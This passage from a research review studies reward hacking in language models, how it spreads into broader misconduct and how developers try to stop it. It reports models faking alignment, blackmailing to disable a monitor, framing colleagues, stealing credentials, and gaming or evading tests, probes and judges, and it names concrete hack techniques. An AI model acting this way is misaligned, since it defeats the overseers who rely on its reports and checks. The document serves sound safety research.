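Filtering may also have skewed the examples toward problems where hacking is awkward. A model under the hack-encouraging prompt will usually hack when it is easy to do so, and the filter will discard those answers. If hacking is awkward, the model may discuss it without doing it, and the filter will keep the answer. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even an easily hacked problem will often yield one honest answer.

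Turner saw the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. A commenter distinguished two claims that this view can conflate. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often, and the second is that training strengthens whatever computation inside the network produced the text. The experiment supports only the first claim. Training favors the easiest way to produce the same words, which may not be the way the model originally produced them. Here, the original way depended on a prompt that was no longer there.

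Azarbal and colleagues don't think recontextualization explains why frontier models hack, since developers don't normally swap prompts like this. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could increase hacking, however well the grader detects it. Their data can't show whether reasoning about what the task requires would also increase hacking. Every task had a wrong test, so a model that used that test to learn the requirement would have learned something false.

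### From small hacks to serious ones

Exploits that succeed generalize more predictably. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate short conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its instructions. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the models then hacked new tasks, including more realistic tasks and tasks where the hack was more egregious. Some models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

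The same thing happens when the training examples involve only minor harm. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that this training raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. In another experiment, the rate rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight, even though the training tasks involved no oversight. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to carry over. GPT-4.1 generalized more than GPT-4.1-mini.

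How far hacking spreads also depends on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* covers about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After finetuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the others significantly more often. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

### From hacking to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave where there are no tests. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that results from narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025) first described it in models finetuned to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, some of these models later gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

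*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), from Anthropic, reports the same effect after reinforcement learning. The design, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe it, had three stages:

1. The model learned that certain hacks exist, either from synthetic documents mixed into its earlier training or from a description in the prompt. The hacks were ending the program before any test ran, returning an object that equals anything, and adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".
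2. It then trained by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production runs, where these hacks earned full reward.
3. Once it was hacking, the researchers tested it on tasks unrelated to coding rewards.

Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such hacks without the first stage. Once the models hacked, they also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

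Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked against this spread: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable there. One such prompt says that the only goal is to pass the tests and that reward hacking counts as aligned behavior in this case. Models trained with such prompts still learned to hack, but the hacking did not spread to other misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the measures that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

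### Why permission changes what a model learns

A model can use the same hack and earn the same reward with or without the inoculation prompt. If it then generalizes differently, the hack alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that training also strengthens the model's interpretation of what it is doing. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Pretraining presumably taught the model that cheating on tests goes with other kinds of bad conduct, so a model that knowingly cheats becomes more like a character who would do those other things too.

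Writing the `median` function that returns 2 for exactly `[1,2,3,4]` is cheating if the user asked for code that meets the specification, but it follows instructions if the user said, "I want to see how weak my tests are, so pass them any way you can." Training on the same code would strengthen deceiving the user in the first case and obeying the user in the second.

A less interesting explanation is that the model might learn to misbehave only when a prompt like the inoculation prompt is present. Evaluations that leave out the prompt would then miss misconduct that training had produced. Researchers would have to test inoculated models under many prompts, including ones that resemble the training prompt, to rule this out.

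Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's general opinion of hacking could replace the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and told it about the available hacks. They then scored its misconduct on ten measures, eight of them from an automated auditor that plays out varied scenarios with the model. In one of the other two, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation to get its employer to expand its role.

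Misconduct increased as the model learned to hack without an inoculation prompt, but with one, its scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. This result independently confirms the central claim of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

The researchers then made another copy of Llama 3.3 read about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a service to developers, who can use it to find and repair flaws. This copy approved of hacking when asked, defended that opinion in debate, and rated its own hacks more favorably. If a model's stated opinion determined what it learned from hacking, this copy should have been safe. It became more misaligned instead:

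| Training | Combined misconduct score of each run (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Hacking, with no inoculation | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Hacking, after reading the documents | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents had already caused some misconduct before any reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but most of the remaining increase came from learning to hack. All the hacking models ended up hacking nearly all the time, so their final hacking rates can't explain the difference in misconduct.

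Similar documents worked when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote some in which reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After training on these and learning to hack, the model gave consequentialist reasons far more often. They conclude that their documents could add an association between hacking and another trait but couldn't override the existing one between hacking and misconduct. They tested one model, and suggest that more documents or more specific ones might override it.

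This complicates the idea that how a model interprets its actions shapes what it learns. The interpretation that seems to matter is the one the model holds while acting, and its answers to questions about hacking don't reveal that reliably. Its written reasoning may not either. If a model writes that a special case for `[1,2,3,4]` is "what the user wants", that might keep it from learning to cheat, or it might be an excuse that doesn't change what it learns.

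### Replications that disagree

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic study with open models: two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. Most runs learned to hack, but misconduct was much less consistent. These are some of the runs that did learn to hack, with the rates at which the models misbehaved in two scenarios like those that Jose and Stastny used:

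| Model | How it knew of the hacks | Disrupted the monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15% | 15% |

Two runs of the same model with the same documents could differ by 26 percentage points. Some of the misconduct had other causes. An Olmo 7B model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned, and the documents alone made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning. The team had already switched to a stricter judge because the original ones marked confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned.

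The study found no clear benefit from inoculation. The team trained Olmo 7B under six variants of the prompt, ranging from one that encouraged hacking to one that warned that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the prompt encouraged it, and misconduct in the two scenarios was highest with inoculation prompts. But the team ran each variant only once, in a setting that it later found to produce less misconduct anyway.

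That setting was a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when a model's output drifts too far from what it would have written before training. With a strong penalty, models often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. They also showed less misconduct than models that reasoned openly about the hack. Perhaps a model that doesn't think of its act as a hack is less likely to learn from it to cheat more generally. But reasoning that hides hacks may also hide other motives, in which case the evaluations would miss some misconduct. The researchers saw the link to the penalty in a few runs and treat it as a hypothesis.

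Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct other than the hacking itself. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without telling them that hacks existed, but both models found hacks anyway. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" and then, for example, replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. The hacking partly carried over to new environments, where the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. On the six evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training.

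The researchers also tried to cause misconduct by reversing the inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt that called reward hacking terrible and forbade it absolutely. If what a model learns depends on how it interprets the act, hacking in defiance of such a prompt should be especially harmful. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered, and the evaluations for other misconduct showed no change. This is weak evidence against the simple version of the theory. The models had already learned to hack when the prompt was added, and they never mentioned it in the transcripts that the researchers read. They may have learned to ignore the prompt rather than defy it.

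Several differences between the studies could explain why only some found broad misconduct:

- **The models.** Claude may have a more consistent character across situations, so that a change in one place spreads further. This can't be the whole story, because GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov finetuned them on insecure code.
- **The variety of hacks.** A model that repeats a few memorized tricks might come to treat hacking as part of what it is, while one that needs many tricks might just acquire a set of tools. Golechha and colleagues make the opposite prediction, that varied hacks would produce a more general tendency and so more misconduct.
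- **Being told about the hacks.** Documents or prompts that describe hacks may give the model a single idea of "reward hacking" that it already connects with bad conduct. A model that finds the hacks by itself may never make that connection.

Publication bias may also distort the picture. One commenter on the Yudelson and Ivanov study knew of several private attempts to produce broad misconduct this way that were never published because they failed.

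### Misconduct only where there is a grader

A larger experiment at Anthropic points to a different kind of generalization. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if a developer did little to prevent hacking.

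Hacker-Opus would do serious harm to satisfy a grader. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building bioweapons because a grader seemed to reward it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. In a simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to hijack the grader. In another simulation, it attacked outside systems that its instructions had put off limits, after describing those systems as real. The checkpoint its training started from never made an unauthorized attack.

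When there was no clear grader, or no misaligned way to a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was aiming to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. This result differs sharply from the broad misconduct that MacDiarmid, who worked on both studies, reported the year before. Hacker-Opus seems to have learned to do whatever the grader rewards rather than to be malicious in general.

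The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent security incidents. Comparing Hacker-Opus with the starting checkpoint doesn't prove this by itself, because Hacker-Opus had also gone through much more reinforcement learning, which could have made it more persistent even if every environment had been sound. A model with the same amount of training on repaired environments would be a better comparison.

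This kind of generalization is in some ways harder for a developer to deal with than broad malice. A model that recommends enslaving humanity will fail almost any test of its character. According to Qi and colleagues, Hacker-Opus's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioral evaluations because the model misbehaves only when cheating would benefit it.

OpenAI's o3 resembles Hacker-Opus more than it resembles the models with broad misconduct. Its reasoning about graders increased during training without any sign of a misaligned persona, and its honesty came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. But successful hacking was very rare in that run, so o3 had little cheating to generalize from. In a comment on the Yudelson and Ivanov study, one of the researchers who examined o3 wrote that when the model took a misaligned action, it often talked itself into an interpretation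 that allowed the action, which had an effect much like an inoculation prompt. If permission changes what a model learns from an action, permission that the model invents for itself might do so too, and this could partly explain why o3 didn't develop a misaligned persona. Nobody has tested this, and Jose and Stastny's results are a reason for doubt, since approval of hacking didn't protect their model.

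### The experiment that is missing

All these studies reinforced either exploits or reasoning produced by prompts about exploits. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have reinforced requirement-seeking reasoning alone, with matched controls, and then tested whether the model exploits graders more often.

The closest evidence comes from Jose and Stastny's experiments, in which models trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled did not become more misaligned. These models had a grader and an incentive to satisfy it, so training against a grader doesn't produce misconduct by itself. But the researchers didn't measure how much these models reasoned about tests, and they looked for blackmail and deception, not for a greater willingness to special-case a weak test later.

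The tasks for a proper experiment would have to be like the original `median` request, where the specification leaves a gap and a correct test fills it. Researchers could write several chains of thought for each task and finetune a separate copy of one model on each kind:

| Group | Chain of thought | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Infers from the test that even lists should return the lower middle value | Lower-middle function |
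| No tests | Settles on the lower middle value without mentioning a test | The same function |
| Rejected exploit | Considers a special case for the visible list, then infers the rule instead | The same function |
| Exploit | Plans a special case for the visible list | Special-cased function |

Every group would have the same prompts, number of examples and length of reasoning. After training, each copy would work on new tasks, some with sound tests, some with weak tests, some with wrong tests and some with none.

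The comparison between the "requirement" and "no tests" groups would matter most. If both exploited weak tests equally often, a model could, at least in this setting, learn to consult tests for information without also learning to cheat on them. If the "requirement" group exploited them more often, any attention to tests would carry some risk. An increase only in the "rejected exploit" group would mean that thinking about exploits is dangerous even when the model decides against them. That would also clarify the result of Azarbal and colleagues, whose traces mixed all of these kinds of reasoning.

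Such a study would need several training runs per group. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, runs that differed only by chance had misconduct scores from 0.25 to 0.36, so a study with one run per group could easily show a difference that was due to chance. The researchers would also have to check that models in the "no tests" group weren't reasoning about the tests without writing it down, for instance by comparing activations.

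Finetuning on prepared text leaves out the pressure that reinforcement learning creates, so a second version of the experiment should let the models develop their own reasoning. One copy would train on vague requests and another on complete ones, both with hidden tests that catch every exploit. According to the two-decision model, only the first copy would learn to reason more about its grader. The researchers would then give both copies tasks with flawed tests and measure how quickly each learned to exploit them. If the copy that had learned to consult tests also found the flaws sooner, it might just have become better at reading tests. To distinguish skill from inclination, the researchers could point out the flaw to both copies and see which of them exploits it.

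## Training methods meant to keep one and remove the other

Suppose a developer trains a model on the original `median` request, which doesn't mention even-length lists, and grades it only with the visible test `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`. The developer could add hidden tests that follow the same rule, such as `median([1,2,9,10]) == 2`, or could complete the request by asking for the lower middle value. Here is how three models would score:

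| Task | Special-cases the visible list | Infers the rule from the test | Ignores the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| With hidden tests | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| With a complete request | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| With both | Fails | Passes | Passes |

As in the two-decision model, hidden tests remove the benefit of exploiting the checker, and a complete request removes the need to guess. With both changes, the model gains nothing by thinking about tests. This makes the training task safe, but it doesn't teach the model to handle vague requests, which users will keep making. A developer who wants to keep requirement-seeking reasoning would do better to include some vague requests whose visible tests resolve the ambiguity, and to use hidden tests throughout.

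### Hidden tests from the same rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues tried this kind of grading on logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). The model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers' verifier renames all the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails while a rule about red cars can still pass.

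Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. Under the ordinary verifier, the model's score began to exceed its score on the renamed puzzles around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that a better verifier can prevent an exploit from developing, though only for one model and one kind of puzzle.

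For `median`, the developer could multiply every number in the list by ten, which should also multiply the answer by ten. The special-cased function and the function that rounds the mean down would both then return 25 for `[10,20,30,40]` instead of 20. The choice of transformation matters, because adding ten to every number would catch the special case but not the rounding.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, uses a monitor that checks for values copied from the visible tests or code that just returns fixed answers. Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to count as a hack, because an honest mistake, such as rounding the mean, can have the same result.

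### Repairing the grader

Developers can look for holes in a grader before any model trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing* the grader, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see where it fails. For `median`, the inputs would be wrong functions, including the special case and the object that equals anything, and each one that passed would reveal a hole.

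Fuzzing with wrong answers won't reveal tests that reject correct work, and those tests create an even stronger incentive to exploit the checker. To address this, *The Verification Horizon* filters out tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. Such tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. After training on the filtered data, a Qwen model scored higher on two software benchmarks and about the same on a third. The scores don't show whether the filter also reduced hacking.

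A strict filter can also remove tasks that teach a model to look for requirements, such as the original `median` request, because they are unclear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful check for this purpose. When a coding model solves a task, a judge examines whether the solution exploited a gap in the tests and whether the hidden tests required unsupported assumptions. For example, a hidden test that expects the lower middle value is fair only if something, such as a visible test, shows that convention.

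Beam's developers also run the tests in a separate environment, so changes an agent makes in its own environment don't reach the grader. This stops the agent from replacing the test program, but it can still submit a function that returns an object that counts as equal to any value. The developers delete later versions of the code and other files that could reveal the solution. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this is hard because building a project with the correct fix applied can leave traces of the fix behind. Xiaomi's team later found many routes to a leaked solution that its existing cleanup hadn't covered.

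### Credit for reporting a faulty test

When a test contradicts the specification, an honest model follows the specification and fails the test. Giving models a way to stop and report the problem reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a similar instruction to evaluate models after training, but an instruction in an evaluation doesn't reinforce reporting. To train models to report these problems, the developer has to reward them for doing so.

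To reward a model for reporting faulty tests, a developer has to know which tests are faulty, and the easiest way is to add the faults deliberately. The developer could give some tasks contradictory tests like those in *ImpossibleBench*, which a model can pass only by cheating. On those tasks, a correct report would earn a reward of 1 and a pass would earn 0. On tasks with sound tests, a correct solution would earn 1 and a false report would be penalized. Without the penalty, a model would report a fault whenever a problem looked too hard.

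This scheme rewards the close reading that requirement-seeking depends on, because the model has to compare the test with the request. But it covers only planted faults. If the developer doesn't know a test is wrong, special-casing it still earns 1, while an honest report earns nothing or loses points. A model that learned to recognize planted faults could report those and exploit the rest.

### How large a penalty has to be

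No developer can repair every test, so another option is to lower the score of attempts that a monitor flags. Suppose an exploit always passes and an honest attempt passes with probability $p$. The monitor flags a share $s$ of the exploits and a share $f$ of the honest attempts, and each flag costs $\lambda$ times the value of a pass. An exploit then earns $1 - \lambda s$ on average and an honest attempt earns $p - \lambda f$, so honest work pays better if

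$$\lambda\,(s - f) > 1 - p$$

To discourage a model from exploiting the checker, a developer can increase the penalty, improve the monitor or choose easier problems. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time, a penalty below 0.7 won't be enough even with a perfect monitor.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems with prompts designed to elicit cheating. A monitor read the model's activations as it wrote code. The researchers had trained the monitor to recognize attempted shortcuts, including those that failed, because monitors trained only on successful exploits often missed failed attempts.

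| Penalty ($\lambda$) | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% to 91% | 5% to 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 or 10 | 1% to 5% | 27% to 32% |

These figures come from the first 120 steps. With a penalty of 1, cheating disappeared after further training, but with 0.5 it remained a problem. Under the strong penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, so many honest solutions were still wrong, and removing cheating had not been enough to teach the model what the task requires.

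### What a penalty does to honest reasoning about tests

A penalty can also teach a model to stop consulting tests. In the two-decision model, requirement-seeking reasoning scores 0.8 on average and ignoring the grader scores 0.5. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of exploits and its false alarms fall only on attempts that use requirement-seeking reasoning, since it has no reason to flag an attempt that never mentions tests. Four ways of treating a flagged attempt then have very different effects:

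| Treatment of flagged attempts | Average score of an otherwise successful exploit | False-alarm rate at which requirement-seeking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Set the score to 0 | 0.05 | 37.5% |
| Subtract 1 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Subtract 10 | −8.5 | 3% |
| Discard the attempt | 1, for the 5% that remain | Never |

The large penalty strongly discourages exploits, but it also discourages requirement-seeking if the monitor wrongly flags more than 3% of it. The filter described earlier wrongly flagged almost half of the requirement-seeking traces, so any of the three score changes would have trained the model to stop using tests as evidence. Discarding flagged attempts only slows learning, because unflagged requirement-seeking attempts still score 0.8. But exploits that the monitor misses keep their full score, so training still reinforces them.

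Jiang and colleagues' success with a penalty of 10 is consistent with this, because competitive programming problems usually state their requirements in full. A model therefore has little to learn from the tests beyond whether its code works.

The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* mainly penalizes agents for looking up the solution, for example by searching for the original pull request or opening the published fix. This seems a good way to avoid penalizing agents for trying to learn the requirements, because reading a visible test to learn a convention involves none of these actions. But it would miss a special case that an agent wrote without outside help. The Qwen Team updates the list of suspicious patterns during training because a stronger model may find new shortcuts. Beam's developers instead have a judge inspect every submission that passes, and give no reward if the judge finds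 a successful hack.

### A benchmark of imperfect monitors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares treatments under the same conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, and the model could cheat by redefining that function in its answer. The researchers ran each condition ten times and counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or if correct solutions nearly vanished. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

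An earlier version of this experiment, from December 2025, gave encouraging results. Untreated models hacked in about 79% of their answers. Penalizing or discarding hacks flagged by a monitor with access to the true labels kept the rate below 1%, and these models solved more problems than a baseline trained without the loophole. A penalty based on a probe (a simple classifier of activations) also eliminated hacking, while inoculation prompting reduced it only partly and inconsistently. But each condition had only three runs, and the probe was trained on examples of similar loopholes.

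In the newer study, the standard probe had not been trained on examples of the loophole, and the model hacked in most runs despite the probe's penalties. The same happened with a judge model that read the answers. Coding performance ended close to where it had started, far below the clean baseline. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of this loophole, it suppressed hacking, but in new runs the model's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

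The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the realistic ones or better, even where the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern, so a model can't learn to exploit them. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, as the formula above predicts for an honest success rate of 35%. Developers therefore have reason to check how predictable a monitor's mistakes are as well as how many it makes.

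Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but made the model more likely to adapt to the probe. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. Discarding flagged attempts stopped the model's activations from shifting away from the probe, but some runs still hacked by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. Discarding attempts flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

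Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the problems before training, instead of 20%, it hacked in only 60% of unmonitored runs, and in those it started about 70 steps later. The model had more chances to earn reward honestly before it found the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge in two other environments. In a medical chat, the flawed reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The combination cut this flattery by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of the clean baseline. In a biography task that rewarded detail, it reduced hallucination by 86 points, compared with only 9 for a redesigned probe. The researchers caution that no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

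This benchmark can't show how training affected requirement-seeking, because the models worked without a chain of thought and performance on well-specified problems doesn't depend much on inferring missing requirements. The coding results from both studies also come from the Qwen 3 family. EleutherAI found that hacking generalized less from one exploit to another in Qwen 3 models than in GPT-OSS, so it may be easier to reduce in Qwen.

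### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues propose recontextualization, a remedy that can leave the tests and the reward unchanged. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages gaming, and the developer then trains it on those answers as though it had written them under a prompt that permits gaming. Wong and colleagues cite the method but didn't include it in their comparison.

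Some invented rates show why the direction matters:

| Prompt | Thinks about tests | Share of those that turn to exploits | Exploits among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't game the tests" | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Plain request | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| "Pass the tests any way you can" | 90% | 50% | 45% |

If the model generates responses under the prompt "Don't game the tests" and is then trained on them under "Pass the tests any way you can", its exploit rate under the permissive prompt falls from 45% toward 2%. Requirement-seeking falls much less, from 45% of attempts toward 38%. The model learns to do the task properly even when the prompt permits cheating, so it should also cheat less under a plain request.

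Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner did the reverse by pairing the plain request with honest answers written under a permissive prompt. At the rates above, removing the exploits leaves 55 of every 100 attempts, 45 of which include reasoning about tests. Training on these therefore pushes the share of attempts that include such reasoning under a plain request from 50% toward 82%. Unless the share of those attempts that lead to exploits falls from 20% to about 12%, the model will cheat more often than before.

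The wording of the discouraging prompt determines whether the remedy preserves the model's use of tests to work out requirements. "Use the tests to learn what the user wants, but don't write special cases for them" would preserve it. "Ignore the tests" would teach the model to guess the convention for even-length lists instead of checking the tests for it.

Even when the method works, it may make a model disobey a user who wants to see how weak the tests are, because the model has been trained to behave the same way whatever the prompt permits. It can also make reinforcement learning less stable, because training on answers written under a different prompt reinforces text that the model might rarely produce under the training prompt.

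*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* keeps the prompt the same and limits how training changes the model's processing of it. The method penalizes the trained model when its predictions for the prompt's words drift from the original model's, but leaves its answers free to change. On three tasks, hacking stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was the same or better. The penalty should help preserve the habit of treating tests as evidence of what the user wants if the original model already has it, but might make the habit harder to learn if it doesn't.

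### Whether the exploit is gone or hidden

The main objection to these methods is that training may remove the signs of exploit-seeking but leave the tendency. This applies most directly to penalties, because an exploit that the monitor misses gets more reward than one it catches. Baker and colleagues saw this with a monitor that read the chain of thought, and Jiang and colleagues saw it with a simple detector based on the words in the code. Penalizing the code that the detector flagged worked at first, but the model changed how it wrote its shortcuts, and by step 240 cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training.

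Developers can reply that changing the task doesn't create this pressure to conceal exploits. A renamed puzzle or a better hidden test makes the exploit fail whether or not anyone notices it, so the model gains nothing by concealing it. Concealment also doesn't help against the penalty on prompt predictions, which doesn't depend on whether an answer is a hack. A model trained this way could still have learned to look for weak tests, but training wouldn't have taught it to hide that it was looking.

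Some results with monitors also suggest that training reduced the model's use of shortcuts rather than teaching it to hide them. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the share of benchmark tasks a model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements, so these figures alone can't rule out evasion. But the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a model that had only hidden its shortcuts should have kept the passes they earned. Jiang and colleagues have stronger evidence. In their results, honest solutions that passed the hidden tests rose from at most 6% of attempts to at least 16%, and a model can't produce those by fooling a monitor.

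A monitor kept out of training provides another check. When the word-based detector failed, the activation monitor, which was not used for training in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts that the detector missed. But the held-out monitor has to work differently from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues found that a model that had learned to get past one judge also lowered the accuracy of three judges it had never trained against by 30 to 34 points.

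Researchers could also remove the monitor and continue training on tasks with known loopholes. If hacking returned much faster than it first developed, the penalties probably suppressed the tendency without removing it. A slow return would suggest that the model had to relearn the exploit, provided the loopholes were no harder to find than before.

None of these checks shows whether requirement-seeking survived. To test that, researchers would need to give the model vague requests with sound tests, then compare its hidden-test scores when it can see the visible tests and when it can't. Suppose seeing the tests raises the score from 50% to 80% before the treatment, but only from 50% to 55% after it. The treatment would then have removed most of the model's ability or willingness to learn from tests, even if its hacking rate had fallen to zero.
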